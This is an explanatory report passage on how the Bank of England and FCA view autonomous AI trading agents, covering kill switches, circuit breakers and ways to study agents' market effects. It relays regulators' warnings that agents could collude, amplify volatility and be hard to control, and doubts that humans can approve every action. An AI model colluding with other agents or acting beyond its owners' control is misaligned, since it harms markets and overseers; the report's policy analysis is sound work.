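By 30 June 2026, the Bank was concerned about how quickly the situation might change. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents responding to the same triggers could make a stressed market more volatile. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. If that is right, the human approval that many firms now rely on won't last as a safeguard.

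In July, the FCA's *The Mills Review* argued that giving AI more freedom to act shifts the danger from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system. It did not recommend rushing to write new rules. In November, the FCA published its expectations for companies that develop or deploy agents in financial services, including technology providers and social media platforms.

Hall returned to the subject that month, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This doesn't contradict the October 2025 statement, which was about the present, because Hall was describing what such agents could do.

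The committee's latest assessment came out on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions between them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority. The committee also noted that problems could arise even when each system does what its owner intended.

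### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Breeden raised market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, as a question for research. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a large price move, while a kill switch stops a particular program or group of programs. In September, Bank governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

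Experience with circuit breakers is mixed. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash appears to have helped, and US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the market-wide breakers. These stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

China had a different experience in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two days in one week, prices fell to the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell immediately. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

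AI agents could respond in the same way if they know the rule. The distance between limits and the length of the pause both matter, and simulated agents might help regulators choose them. Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, already uses simulated markets to study agents that act as portfolio managers. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is also involved.

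Another weakness of a kill switch is that regulators who stop all the programs that are selling may also stop those that would have bought. Many systems withdrew by themselves during the Flash Crash, which is partly why some share prices fell to a cent. A switch that stops only new sales would reduce this problem, although owners who can't sell may not want their programs to buy either.

Breeden also suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. An agent told to protect market stability would sometimes have to give up a profit that a rival without that goal could take. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule would probably have to apply to everyone. By contrast, a regulator can check whether firms obey limits on borrowing and position size without knowing an AI model's goals.

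### Warnings and observed harm

The Flash Crash caused real losses, and the petrol study found higher margins that drivers appear to have paid for. The regulators' statements about today's trading agents mostly concern what could happen. None identifies a market crash that AI agents caused or a proven case of collusion between them. The incidents in the Bank's November report are evidence that agents are difficult to control, but the Bank did not present them as trading losses.

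Crowded selling has also occurred for other reasons. In the same report, the Bank described hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' bond markets. It had information suggesting that sales by these funds contributed to the rise in French government borrowing costs. The Bank did not blame AI for this. If many AI agents sell during a future market fall, that alone would not show that AI made the fall worse, because people might have sold just as quickly.

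The lack of observed harm in the six months since Robinhood's launch is also very weak evidence that its customers' agents don't make crashes more likely. If crashes like the one in 2010 happen about once every ten years, the chance of getting through six months without one is about 95%. If AI agents doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 90%.

### What field data can and can't show

Records of real orders can show who sold, in what sequence, and whether accounts that use the same model tend to trade together, but they rarely show why. Two agents may buy the same stock because they share a model, because they read the same good news, or because one is copying the other.

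European and British rules require investment firms to report a code for the algorithm responsible for each trade. But each firm chooses its own codes, so regulators can't tell from the records whether two firms' programs rely on the same language model. A common label for the underlying model would let regulators compare pairs of agents that share a model with pairs that don't, using trades in the same stock on the same day.

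Service outages offer another way to separate a model's effect on trading from the effect of news. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2024) studied hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and found that trading in US shares fell, especially in companies with recent news. An outage usually has nothing to do with a company's prospects, so this is fairly good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT to make trading decisions. Researchers could repeat the study with agents to check whether accounts trade less alike when a popular model is down, though the results would apply to ordinary trading and not to a panic.

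Randomized tests are difficult in finance. A broker could give a randomly chosen half of its customers access to an agent and compare the two halves' returns. That would show whether the agent helps its owner, but it would miss any effect on prices, because both halves trade in the same market. Assad and colleagues could compare one town with another because their petrol markets were largely separate, but a stock such as Apple has only one market.

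Regulators could instead vary the rules from stock to stock. In 2016, the SEC began a two-year trial that changed the minimum price step for about 1,200 smaller US companies and left it unchanged for a similar number as a comparison. A trial of limits on AI agents could use the same design, but agents kept out of one stock might move to another, and the difference between the groups would then overstate the effect of a rule covering every stock.
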